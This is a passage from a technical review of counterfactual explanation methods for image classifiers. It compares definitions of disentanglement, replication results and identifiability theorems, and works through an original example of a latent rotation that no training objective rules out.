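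Lang and colleagues tested six classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. They counted how many images changed class when they altered up to ten of the selected coordinates, and compared StylEx with a version whose generator was trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
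| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier in training made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten coordinates were rarely enough to change an image's class, and it took forty to change the class of 94% of the images.

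Two teams tried to replicate this work. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt the model in different software and loaded the only trained weights the original team had released. For the age classifier, they found the same top four coordinates, which controlled skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour, confirming that the search works on that model.

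Van de Geijn and colleagues couldn't confirm the more important claim, that training with the classifier produces coordinates specific to it. The training code wasn't available, and the original training had taken about a week on eight GPUs, so they trained their own model on small images of the digits 8 and 9. Training often got stuck, and the model whose reconstructions they show had used a faulty classifier that always output "8", so it was in effect trained without a classifier.

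The other team, whose paper is also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, did train new models on three datasets, at lower resolution. Its results support the claims that the coordinates are distinct and can change the classifier's output. The team also found that the images became less realistic as more coordinates were altered, which is a problem for any explanation that needs to alter forty. It warns that its results can't be compared directly with the original's because its images are poorer.

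### Translating the classifier's own representation

In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer instead work with the numbers the classifier computes between its input and its output, called h. A single number in h rarely means anything by itself, because networks tend to spread each concept over many numbers.

The method trains a second network, T, which translates h into several groups of numbers called factors. One factor might represent which digit an image shows and another its colour. T is invertible, so the translation loses no information. The user can change one factor, translate the factors back into a new h, and run the rest of the classifier on the result. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy stays the same.

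The user defines each concept with pairs of images that share it, such as two red digits. For a pair that shares concept F, training assumes that the two images' values for factor F are correlated, with a correlation σ, and that all their other factors are independent. The part of the loss that compares the pair is

( T(h_b)_F − σ · T(h_a)_F )² / (1 − σ²).

If σ = 0.9 and a factor is a single number, the loss is about 0.05 for two images that both have the value 1, and 19 if one has the value 1 and the other −1. Other terms pull all the factors towards independent bell curves and prevent T from shrinking everything to zero. An extra factor, the residual, captures whatever the user's concepts don't cover.

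When suitable pairs are hard to find, the user can draw two sketches that differ in the concept, for example one with round lines and one with angular lines. A program then redraws the training images in both styles.

Esser and colleagues used this to test which properties of an image don't affect a classifier's predictions. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in random colours, with about 97% accuracy, and divided its last hidden layer into digit, colour and residual factors. Changing the colour factor in small random steps hardly affected the predicted digit, but changing the digit factor did affect it. The predictions of a larger network trained to recognise animals depended on how round the shapes in a picture were, but not on whether the picture was grey.

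This approach can only separate reasons that the user has thought of. If a melanoma classifier relied on ink and nobody supplied pairs of images for ink, the ink would end up in the residual with everything else. The altered h also might not correspond to any possible image, in which case the classifier's response to it would be weak evidence of how the classifier behaves on real images.

### Are these the classifier's own reasons?

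The main objection to all of these methods is that finding separate changes that affect the output doesn't show that the classifier separates its reasons the same way. For example, the 3D Shapes classifier accepts red objects and cyan floors. One control could turn the object red, and another could turn the object red and the floor cyan. Both produce the requested output, and a disentangler can easily tell them apart. Only the difficulty of undoing the larger change would discourage this pair of controls.

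Something similar happened in DISSECT's own experiments. When a scene had a red object and a floor that wasn't cyan, the only way to make the classifier reject it was to change the object's colour. One control turned the object orange and the other turned it violet. The method therefore presented one reason as two, which counts as a success under the distinctness score.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also varied the weight of the disentangler for the face photographs, which shows how far distinctness can come apart from relevance.

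| Weight of the disentangler, λᵣ | Distinctness | Requested class obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 59.8% |

At a weight of 10, the controls were easy to tell apart but had almost stopped affecting the classifier as requested. A user would notice this by checking importance, but could not tell from any score in the table that a model had split one reason in two or merged two reasons into one.

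Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) argue in *GLANCE* that most generators used for explanation are trained from scratch on a dataset, so the explanations are more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier. StylEx's results on faces are consistent with this. Its search worked nearly as well when the generator was trained without the classifier, so the division into eyebrows, glasses and hair must come largely from the photographs and the generator's design. Similarly, when Esser and colleagues made faces more bearded in a model trained without image pairs, the apparent gender changed in three of four examples, because beards and gender are correlated in the photographs.

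Ghandeharioun and colleagues reply that DISSECT trains its generator together with the classifier's signal, which ties the controls to the classifier's reasoning. This ensures that the controls affect the output, but it doesn't determine how the reasons are divided among them. They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find every bias or give every control a clear meaning, and they suggest letting users supply some of the concepts. Rodríguez and colleagues also concede that DiVE depends on a well-disentangled autoencoder, and that data alone can't generally determine the right latents. They argue that a little entanglement only makes the explanations slightly harder to interpret, and that a user who fears missing a reason can ask for more explanations.

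Kori and colleagues propose building the generator's latents from features the classifier has already computed. They say the resulting images contain only what is important to the classifier. That claim seems too strong, since a classifier's features can include information that its final step doesn't use. Their method also fits some of the latents to attributes people have named in advance, so people still determine part of how the latents are divided.

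Another way to avoid the mismatch is to build a classifier that uses separate concepts from the start. *VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) did this for digits, with individual lines as the concepts. They trained a network to recognise whether two images differed by exactly one line, then used it to make each relevant latent control one line. An explanation turns one digit into another in steps, ideally a line at a time. Finding the best order means comparing every possible path. With eight latents there are 256 combinations and 6,305 steps between them, and the number of steps roughly triples with each further latent.

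Requiring one line per latent lowered the classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 98.0%. Poels and Menkovski take this as a sign that the requirement doesn't fit perfectly with how the classes are best represented. If so, a classifier trained only for accuracy probably doesn't divide digits into lines, and an explanation that did so would be easier to follow but less faithful to the classifier.

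The correct way to divide a decision into reasons may also be unclear. A classifier that adds up ten features and compares the total with a threshold could be said to have ten reasons or one. For 3D Shapes, the researchers had written the rule themselves, so they knew there were two reasons. Nobody has written such a rule for a classifier trained on real photographs of skin, so a user who obtains five controls can't tell whether the classifier has five reasons or only three, some of which the method has split.

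## Where the definitions give different verdicts

Researchers judge disentanglement by causal influence, by control through a conditional variable, or by the absence of leftover information. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Let each data point consist of two numbers, a colour c and a shape s, each following a standard normal distribution. The classifier returns y = c, regardless of s. The decoder takes latents z and a requested output ỹ, and returns a new colour and shape.

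In the causal test, setting ỹ should change the classifier's output and setting z should not, so ỹ takes the place of the relevant latents α. In the control test, the classifier should return exactly ỹ, whatever z is. In the information test, a probe should not be able to predict y from z.

### When colour and shape are independent

Suppose first that colour and shape are independent. An encoder could store both, z = (c, s), while the decoder ignores c and returns (ỹ, s). Control is perfect, and z has no influence on the classifier's output. But a probe can read y from z exactly, because z contains c.

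Now let z = s, and let the decoder return (0, s) whatever the user requests. Then z contains no information about the output, but the user cannot control the output. Together with the previous example, this shows that neither condition implies the other.

The second model is artificial, since it can't reconstruct any colour except 0. With perfect reconstruction, the absence of information guarantees control, because new pairs of z and output are as typical as the ones the decoder already reconstructs. In practice reconstruction is never perfect, so some requests can still fail. Control doesn't guarantee the absence of information, even with perfect reconstruction, and the model that stores both numbers is a counterexample.

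In real networks, too, control can improve while information barely changes. Martinsson trained conditional autoencoders on chest X-rays to explain a classifier for fluid around the lungs. Consistency training raised the R² between requested and actual outputs from −1.41, which is worse than a constant guess, to 0.993, but the probe's R² rose only from 0.48 to 0.51. Martinsson stopped training early to save time and warns against strong conclusions. The decoder gained this control by adding adversarial patterns, so the images were not a good explanation despite the near-perfect control.

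Causal influence and control can also disagree. If the decoder returned (−ỹ, s), the output would depend entirely on ỹ, but a request for 1 would produce −1. This is a failure when ỹ is a requested output, but the same sign flip would be harmless for a learned latent α, because nobody decides in advance which direction of α means "more".

### When colour predicts shape

If colour and shape have a correlation of 0.8, each explains 64% of the variance in the other (0.8² = 0.64). With z = s and a decoder that returns (ỹ, s), control is perfect and the shape stays fixed, but a probe can still predict colour from z with an R² of 0.64 because shape is correlated with colour. The same is true of any encoder that keeps the whole shape in z.

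An adversary would push the encoder to keep only the part of the shape that colour doesn't predict:

z = (s − 0.8c) / 0.6, which means that s = 0.8c + 0.6z.

This z is the residual from a linear regression of shape on colour, rescaled to a variance of 1. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (Bounos, Groisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normal distributions, subtracting the regression's prediction removes the dependence with the least change to the variable.

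The new z is independent of colour, and the decoder can still reconstruct every example by returning (ỹ, 0.8ỹ + 0.6z). But raising the requested output by 1 now moves the shape by 0.8, although the classifier ignores shape. This happens because z now accounts for only 36% of the variance in shape, and the decoder has to supply the rest from ỹ. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that if two attributes are dependent and their latents are independent, at least one group of latents must lack some information about its own attribute.

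The causal objective of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues leads to the decoder from the previous paragraph, with α in place of ỹ. To match their setting, let the classifier return a class whose probability rises with c, and consider linear decoders that reproduce the data's distribution exactly. The influence of α is greatest when colour depends on α alone, so c = α. Write the shape as aα + bz, with α and z independent. A correlation of 0.8 requires a = 0.8, and a variance of 1 requires a² + b² = 1, so b is 0.6 (or −0.6, which only reverses the direction of z).

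A decoder that returned (α, z) would not change the shape when α changed, but it would generate colours and shapes with no correlation. This lowers the log-likelihood by −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 nats, per example. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that when the true factors are correlated and the prior makes the latents independent, a model can match the data's distribution only if its latents mix the factors.

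They also trained 4,260 models to see whether existing methods avoid the problem in practice. In one dataset, an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. Even the model with the best disentanglement score out of 180 had two latents that each mixed size and angle.

| Data | z | Decoder returns | Causal test | Control test | Probe's R² | Shift in shape when ỹ rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
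| Independent | (c, s) | (ỹ, s) | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | s | (0, s) | Fail | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | s | (−ỹ, s) | Pass | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| Correlated | s | (ỹ, s) | Pass | Pass | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correlated | (s − 0.8c) / 0.6 | (ỹ, 0.8ỹ + 0.6z) | Pass | Pass | 0 | 0.8 |

The last model is the only one that passes all three tests, and the only one that moves the shape. The model above it passes the causal test when someone sets ỹ and z separately, but generating new examples by drawing them independently would misrepresent the data.

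### Should a counterfactual keep the correlation?

Zhao and colleagues want counterfactuals to be realistic, which favours letting the shape change. For a data point with colour −1 and shape −1 and a requested output of 2, the decoder that keeps the shape fixed returns (2, −1). Among real data points with colour 2, shape has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so fewer than one in 100,000 has a shape as low as −1. The other decoder returns (2, 1.4), which is an ordinary data point. A decoder has probably never had to produce anything like (2, −1) in training, and a real classifier may respond erratically to it.

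The objection to the realistic version is that it shows a change in a feature the classifier never uses. Someone who sees the shape rise by 2.4 while the colour rises by 3 will probably conclude that both matter to the classifier.

Träuble and colleagues object more generally to latents that copy the correlations in the training data, for three reasons. First, people can easily imagine foot length changing without body height, or the reverse, even though the two are strongly correlated. Second, a model that separates them should cope better with a population in which the correlation is different. Third, a fair decision should not depend on a protected attribute that correlates with a relevant one.

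A user of the decoder that moves the shape can learn that shape alone has no effect by varying z, because raising z by 1 shifts the shape by 0.6 and leaves the output unchanged. A user who sees only counterfactuals for different values of ỹ can't learn this. The realistic version seems better for advising a loan applicant, who needs a combination that people actually achieve. Holding the shape fixed is a more direct way to find out what a classifier uses, as long as the classifier's response to unusual inputs can be trusted.

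### Definitions that refer to the factors themselves

The decoder that keeps the shape fixed does better under several published definitions. Funke and colleagues replace independence with conditional independence. In this example, their definition requires y and z to be independent among data points of the same colour and among data points of the same shape. Both conditions hold when z = s, because fixing the colour fixes y and fixing the shape fixes z. The regression residual fails the second condition, because z falls as the colour rises among data points of the same shape.

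One test of the idea was to estimate two attributes from noisy measurements. When the attributes had a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, estimates from independent latents explained 69.8% of the variance, and 65.0% once the correlation disappeared. Estimates from conditionally independent latents explained 90.9% in both cases. Another test was to train classifiers on photographs in which most men smiled and most women didn't. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the unsmiling men, compared with 25% for one trained with conditional independence.

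The method needs labels for the attributes, and someone has to know which correlations to disregard. A person explaining a classifier usually has its outputs but no labels for shape. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) also propose a definition for dependent factors and report that existing measures fail on data with such factors.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) calls a latent "restrictive" if changing it changes only its own factor, and "consistent" if holding it fixed keeps its factor fixed whatever the other latents do. This meaning of "consistent" differs from agreement between requested and actual outputs. Both decoders for the correlated data are consistent for colour, but only the one that returns (ỹ, s) is restrictive. Neither property depends on whether the factors are correlated. According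 to the paper, no known earlier quantitative definition measured restrictiveness.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. They argue that two properties define disentanglement. An encoder is modular if each part of its code depends on only one factor, and explicit if the whole code determines all the factors. Three simple encoders show why both are necessary:

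- An encoder that always returns the same code is modular but useless.
- An encoder that rotates the factors into one another is explicit but mixes them.
- An encoder that copies every factor into every part of the code is explicit but not modular.

They prove that if an encoder is both modular and explicit, each factor can be recovered from its own part of the code.

In the worked example, we can treat y and z together as the code. The code is not modular if z stores both numbers, which resembles the copying encoder, or if z is the regression residual, which resembles the rotation. With z = s, the code is modular and explicit. But a definition based on these properties can't replace a test of control, because they depend only on the encoder. The code would still be modular and explicit if the decoder ignored ỹ and returned (0, s).

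Zhang and Sugiyama also criticise definitions based on mutual information for assuming that the distribution of the factors never changes. The probe in the worked example has the same weakness. With z = s and a decoder that returns (ỹ, s), its R² falls from 0.64 to 0 when the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, although the encoder and decoder stay the same.

An earlier paper, *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018), avoids this by considering which combinations of values are possible rather than how common they are. It uses a "functional definition of disentanglement", which applies to transformations of a network's internal variables. A group of variables is modular if each of its possible values can occur with every possible value of the rest. Colour and shape meet this condition at a correlation of 0.8, because every combination is possible, but not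 at a correlation of 1.

These verdicts all assume that "shape" means s. We could instead describe each data point by its colour and by u = (s − 0.8c) / 0.6, the shape relative to what is usual for that colour. The decoder that changes s then keeps u fixed, while the decoder that keeps s fixed lowers u by 1.33 whenever ỹ rises by 1. Similarly, making a person taller "with the same feet" could mean keeping the length of their feet the same in centimetres or in proportion to their height. The classifier's output doesn't determine which description to use, because it is c under both.

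Definitions based on the decoder's derivatives don't require anyone to name the factors, but they depend on how the data are recorded. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires different latents to move the data in perpendicular directions. The decoder that returns (ỹ, s) meets this requirement, since its directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the other decoder fails it with (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6). If the dataset recorded u in place of s, the verdicts would reverse.

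An even stricter condition in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) requires different factors to affect different coordinates of the data. The decoder that returns (ỹ, s) meets this condition, but a decoder that generates photographs of a coloured circle would not, because the circle's colour and outline affect some of the same pixels.

### Two meanings of "independent of the latents"

Martinsson's definition of functional disentanglement requires an effect that is independent of the latent space. This could mean that the classifier's response to a given request is the same for every z, which is the control test without the requirement that the response equal ỹ. It could also mean that the change in the data, which is what a person sees, is the same for every z.

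Märtens and Yau (2020), in *Neural Decomposition*, provide a way to make the second meaning exact. They split a conditional decoder into a constant, a term for each input and an interaction:

g(z, ỹ) = g₀ + g₁(z) + g₂(ỹ) + g₁₂(z, ỹ).

Without further conditions, the split is arbitrary, because the interaction term could account for the whole function. Märtens and Yau therefore require g₁ and g₂ to average to zero, and g₁₂ to average to zero over z for every ỹ and over ỹ for every z. These conditions make the split unique. When z and ỹ vary independently, they also make the variances of the terms add up to the total variance, so each term has a definite share of it.

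When a user changes the request from ỹ₁ to ỹ₂, the data change by

g₂(ỹ₂) − g₂(ỹ₁) + g₁₂(z, ỹ₂) − g₁₂(z, ỹ₁).

This change in the data is independent of the latents z exactly when the interaction g₁₂ is zero. If g₁₂ = 0, the change is the same for every z. Conversely, if the change doesn't depend on z, the difference between the two interaction terms is constant in z. That difference averages to zero over z, so it must be zero, which means g₁₂ doesn't depend on ỹ. Since g₁₂ also averages to zero over ỹ, it is zero everywhere.

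The table applies this to three decoders that all return the colour ỹ and differ only in the shape they return. The variance shares hold when z and ỹ are independent standard normal draws.

| Shape returned | Share from z alone | Share from ỹ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8ỹ + 0.6z | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| z if ỹ is positive, −z if it is negative | 0% | 0% | 100% |

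The classifier's response is the same for every z in all three cases, but the third decoder does not satisfy the second meaning. This decoder can arise when colour and shape are independent and the encoder stores s for positive colours and −s for negative ones. Then z contains no information about colour and reconstruction is perfect, but changing the sign of the request flips the shape. The opposite failure occurs if the decoder returns the colour ỹ + 0.5z and the shape z. Changing the request then always changes the data in the same way, but the classifier's response to any one request varies with z.

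The second decoder in the table satisfies both meanings, although it changes the shape. Independence from the latents therefore doesn't rule out counterfactuals that display an irrelevant feature. That depends on whether g₂, the part of the effect that is the same for everyone, changes anything besides colour.

Märtens and Yau tested the split on artificial data with 25 features whose true variance shares they knew. The full method recovered the correct shares, while a decoder without the zero-average conditions gave arbitrary ones. In immune cells exposed to one of two bacterial stimulants, they found genes with strong interactions, meaning that the effect of the stimulant depended on how far the cell's response had progressed. Removing such an interaction to satisfy a definition would make the model worse, because the interaction is a finding about the cells.

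The method was designed for tables, where each column has its own meaning, but it was also tried on photographs of faces. The conditions were gender, smiling, glasses and beard, and a single latent came to represent background brightness. The interactions between brightness and the conditions were small and mostly affected areas such as long hair and the edges of glasses.

They then removed all smiling men from the training photographs and tested whether the trained models could generate them. An ordinary conditional autoencoder produced unclear images, while the decomposed one produced better images and gave real photographs of smiling men a higher average log-likelihood (−2,497 compared with −3,181). This suggests that a decoder with the right structure can handle combinations missing from its training data. But the model had no interaction term between gender and smiling. This built in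 the assumption that a smile changes men's and women's faces in the same way, which the training photographs couldn't test because they contained no smiling men.

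## When the separation can be recovered from data

A definition of disentanglement helps in practice only if training can find a model that satisfies it. Training usually uses only the images and the classifier's outputs. If two models fit this data equally well but divide the information differently, more data of the same kind won't show which one is right.

Latents are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering them or measuring one on a different scale. Without identifiability, two training runs can produce different explanations of the same classifier, with no sign of a problem in either run.

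### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose a model of faces has two independent latents, each following a standard normal distribution. The first, z₁, controls the tilt of the head, and the second, z₂, controls the length of the hair. Now define two new latents:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2.

This rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, which looks the same after rotation, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder can turn u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ and then draw the face. It produces the same faces as the first decoder, with the same frequencies, but raising u₁ by 1 changes both tilt and hair length by 0.71.

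Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem also arises with non-normal distributions. Given two or more independent latents with any smooth distribution, there are other latents with the same distribution that generate the same data. One way to construct them is to replace each latent with the normal value at the same percentile, rotate the result, and convert back. Locatello explains in the doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) that changing any one of the original latents changes all the new ones, so a representation that is disentangled for one set of latents must be entangled for the other.

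According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), infinite data would not help because both models predict the same data. By contrast, even simple classifiers approach the best possible accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have a structure that some training methods happen to favour. But success then depends on the method's assumptions matching the data, and they argue that researchers should state those assumptions explicitly.

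### What the classifier's output adds

A classifier's output provides extra information about each image. In the linear case, under the conditions of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' Proposition 3, this means the relevant latent must follow the direction the classifier uses, though the remaining latents can still rotate among themselves.

This leftover rotation is harmless if it is the same for every image, because the user keeps all of z fixed. But a flexible decoder can rotate the remaining latents by an angle that depends on the classifier's output. Features such as head tilt and hair length can then change even when z is fixed.

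### A shape that turns when the colour changes

The following example is original to this report. Each object has a colour c and a shape s. The colour is one number, and the shape is two, say how much wider and how much taller the object is than average. All three numbers are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The classifier returns y = c, whatever the shape.

Write R(θ) for a rotation of the two shape numbers by the angle θ, and choose any number k. The encoder and decoder are

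z = R(−kc) s and g(z, ỹ) = (ỹ, R(kỹ) z).

The encoder turns the shape by an amount that depends on the colour, and the decoder turns it back by an amount that depends on the requested colour. For every k, this model is perfect by four standards:

- Reconstruction: when ỹ = c, the two rotations cancel and the decoder returns (c, s) exactly.
- Control: the generated colour is always ỹ, so the classifier returns the requested output whatever z is.
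- Independence: among objects of any one colour, z is a rotated round cloud, which is the same round cloud as for every other colour. No probe or adversary could find any information about the output in z.
- Data fidelity: drawing ỹ and z independently from standard normal distributions gives colours and shapes with exactly the right distribution.

Yet the counterfactual for an object with colour c is

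(ỹ, R(k(ỹ − c)) s),

so the shape turns by the angle k for each unit of colour. The table shows the shapes returned for an object with colour 0 and shape (1, 0), which is wider than average and of average height.

| k, per unit of colour | Shape when ỹ = 0 | Shape when ỹ = 1 | Shape when ỹ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 45° | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| 90° | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

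With k at 90 degrees, requesting a colour of 1 turns a wide object into a tall one. Someone who saw this counterfactual would probably conclude that the classifier uses shape.

None of the main training objectives prevents this. For every k, the reconstruction and consistency losses are zero and the requested colour has the same causal influence on the output. The reversal term in Progressive Exaggeration doesn't prevent it either, because encoding the changed object gives back the original z, and decoding z with the original colour restores the original object exactly.

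Training may still favour k = 0, because a decoder is simpler if the shape it produces does not depend on ỹ. But this would be a helpful tendency of the network, and nothing guarantees it.

The example needs at least two shape numbers. If the shape were a single standard normal number, a continuous, invertible encoder could only keep it or flip its sign for each colour, and it couldn't switch between the two without a jump as the colour changed. The earlier decoder that flipped the shape for negative colours had such a jump where the colour is zero.

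### Assumptions that exclude the turning shape

Requiring a linear decoder excludes the example, because R(kỹ)z multiplies functions of ỹ by z. This requirement is a serious limitation, since a linear decoder can't produce convincing photographs.

The problem remains even if we assume that the shape numbers aren't normally distributed. That assumption rules out this particular rotation, but the decoder could still convert each shape number to a normally distributed one, rotate the pair by an angle that depends on the colour, and convert back, as in the construction for the impossibility theorem.

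A third option is to penalise the distance between an object and its counterfactual. Among decoders with perfect control, the one that preserves the shape makes the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues' definition already requires small changes, and DiVE's search includes such a penalty. The result then depends on how the user measures distance.

Märtens and Yau's decomposition also detects the turning. The share of the variance in the generated shape that z alone accounts for is e^(−k²), with k in radians. When k is 90 degrees per unit, this share is only 8%, and the interaction between z and ỹ accounts for the other 92%. Requiring the interaction to be zero forces k to be 0, but it would also prevent a decoder from drawing a smile in different places on different faces.

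The most useful assumption is that the conditional variable and the remaining latents move the data in perpendicular directions. In the example, the derivatives of the decoder's output are

∂g/∂ỹ = (1, k · R(kỹ)z turned by 90°) and ∂g/∂zᵢ = (0, R(kỹ)eᵢ),

where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The inner product of ∂g/∂ỹ with ∂g/∂z₁ is −kz₂, and with ∂g/∂z₂ it is kz₁. Both are zero for every z only if k = 0, so perpendicular derivatives exclude the turning shape.

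They also exclude every other smooth decoder that changes the shape when the colour changes, as long as control is perfect and z can still produce every small change of shape. The effects of z₁ and z₂ together then cover every direction in which the shape can change, so a change in ỹ whose effect is perpendicular to both can't change the shape. Rotating z by the same angle for every colour is still possible, but harmless.

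This reasoning extends to other smooth classifiers with a single numerical output, provided that ỹ and z together cover every direction in which the data can vary. With perfect control, changing z moves the data along a surface on which the classifier's output is constant. Among moves that stay within the set of possible data points, one perpendicular to this surface therefore raises the output fastest. Once the user chooses how to measure distance, the classifier and the set of possible data points determine every counterfactual.

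### Definitions based on effects on the data

Several researchers have tried to define factors by how they change the data, without relying on the factors' statistical distribution. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* distinguishes two versions of this idea. A change to an image is extrinsically disentangled if it corresponds to changing a single latent. It is intrinsically disentangled if it corresponds to changing one group of variables inside the network, such as certain channels in a hidden layer, while the other variables keep their values.

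The researchers looked inside the network because many generative models draw their latents independently, while properties such as skin colour and hair colour tend to occur together. Internal variables can be correlated because they depend on the same latents, but it may still be possible to change them separately. To test a group of channels, the researchers generated two images and inserted the group's values from the second into the network while it was generating the first. If the group controls the background, the hybrid should show the first image's object in front of the second image's background.

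The paper proves that setting a group of internal variables to new values is a disentangled change exactly when the results are always images the original model could have produced. It does not prove that training will produce suitable groups, or that only one division is possible. The turning shape meets this condition for every k, because changing ỹ does not change z and every combination of ỹ and z gives a possible object.

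*Mechanistic Independence* goes further and proves when the data determine the factors. The main theorem for its strictest condition has three requirements:

1. The true factors affect disjoint sets of coordinates, such as different pixels.
2. No true factor can be split into smaller parts that also affect disjoint coordinates.
3. The learned decoder has the same number of factors, and these also affect disjoint coordinates.

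If the decoder also reproduces the data, each learned factor matches one true factor, up to reordering and invertible changes within a factor. The proof is by contradiction. If one true factor were spread over two learned factors, the disjoint effects of the learned factors would split that true factor into smaller parts, which the second requirement rules out.

This result holds near each point in the latent space. A separate theorem extends it to the whole space under certain conditions, including that the space has no holes. The factors can be statistically dependent, because the proof doesn't use their distribution.

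The paper also gives three weaker conditions, each with its own theorem and, in some cases, extra requirements.

| Condition on the effects of different factors | When it fails for images of several objects |
|---|---|
| They never reach the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, transparency or partly hidden objects |
| They may overlap, but neither set of pixels contains the other | One object is visible only as a reflection in another |
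| Mixing the factors always increases the number of affected pixels | Possible only if objects share more than half their pixels, when one number describes each object |
| They simply add up (the simplest of a series of conditions) | Usually also shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects |

The turning shape violates the first condition unless k = 0, since ỹ and z both affect the shape coordinates.

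The third condition, which tolerates more overlap, is too hard to optimise directly, so the researchers used a substitute that penalises pixels affected by more than one factor. They tested it on artificial data with two, three or five factors. The substitute worked reliably when the overlap was small, but training settled on a poor solution more often when there was more overlap.

### Perpendicular effects as a definition

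*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* defines factors by their perpendicular effects. Photographs are more likely to meet this condition than the one requiring factors to change disjoint sets of pixels, because two factors can change the same pixels as long as the inner product of their effects is zero. The theory also requires that any change in the latents' directions of effect that appears when several latents vary together also appears when they vary one at a time. It assumes a very smooth, invertible decoder.

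Two main results give conditions under which the data determine the latents up to reordering and changes of scale. The first applies to independent latents, at most one of which can be normally distributed, and also restricts the decoder's behaviour at extreme values. The second allows dependent latents, but each must have a limited range, and every combination of values within those ranges must be possible.

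The limited ranges matter because they produce a latent space with corners. If two latents fill a square, rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. One new latent can then reach its highest value only when the other is in the middle of its range, so some combinations of values are missing. Normally distributed latents form a round cloud with no corners, so a fixed rotation can't be detected.

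The proof for latents with limited ranges compares two decoders that both satisfy the assumptions and fit the data. After rescaling, the latents of each decoder fill a cube, and the map from one cube to the other must send faces to faces. At a corner, perpendicularity forces each latent of one decoder to line up with exactly one latent of the other. The extra condition on joint changes extends this alignment to the rest of the cube.

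All three variables in the turning-shape example are normally distributed, so neither result applies to it directly. Requiring perpendicularity alone would leave a fixed rotation undetermined, and that rotation could mix colour with shape. Supplying the classifier's output as ỹ removes that mixture, and the calculation with derivatives removes the turning.

The two papers' results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. *Mechanistic Independence* states that perpendicular effects, without further statistical assumptions, determine the latents only up to linear mixing and shifts, even for a very restricted class of decoders. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* presents its results as a challenge to the belief that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it assumes either that the latents are independent and at most one is normal, or that they have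 a limited range and every combination is possible. Its results are also compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns methods that make no such assumptions.

Experiments on artificial data support the idea. The researchers trained 720 models with three, six or nine latents, half of them with a penalty on effects that weren't perpendicular. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the true latents. The models with the penalty often came close, whether or not the latents were independent.

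A further experiment may explain why variational autoencoders sometimes separate factors without supervision. For each input, such a model usually draws its latents from a distribution with independent noise in each latent, which earlier work had shown encourages the latents to have perpendicular effects. When a more flexible distribution was used instead, a standard disentanglement score from 0 to 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes, although the score with the original distribution varied widely between runs.

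This tendency probably gives less protection to models with a conditional variable. The noise applies to the latents in z, while the decoder receives ỹ without noise, so nothing similar encourages ỹ and z to have perpendicular effects. A plain autoencoder like Martinsson's has no noise. The penalty could be added to either kind of model, but the researchers say computing it efficiently for high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

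All these theorems concern only the generator. They give conditions under which the latents match the factors that produced the data. Someone would still have to find out which latents affect a classifier's output, and the classifier may respond to a combination of factors, such as the total amount of red. Perpendicularity is also part of a definition, so the theorems can't show that the features a classifier uses are factors of this kind.

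### Guarantees for features used in prediction

*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that does involve prediction. Its method, CLAP, learns features from images and labels and uses them in its own simple classifier. CLAP assumes that a disease causes core features, such as the shape of the heart, and is unrelated to style features, such as the type of scanner. It also assumes that the core features are independent and normally distributed among patients with the same diagnosis.

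CLAP trains two variational autoencoders that share a decoder. The first predicts the label from the core features it finds in the image. The second takes the label as an input, which helps determine the features but means this autoencoder can't be used alone for prediction. The shared decoder forces both to use the same latents, and a penalty removes latents the model doesn't need.

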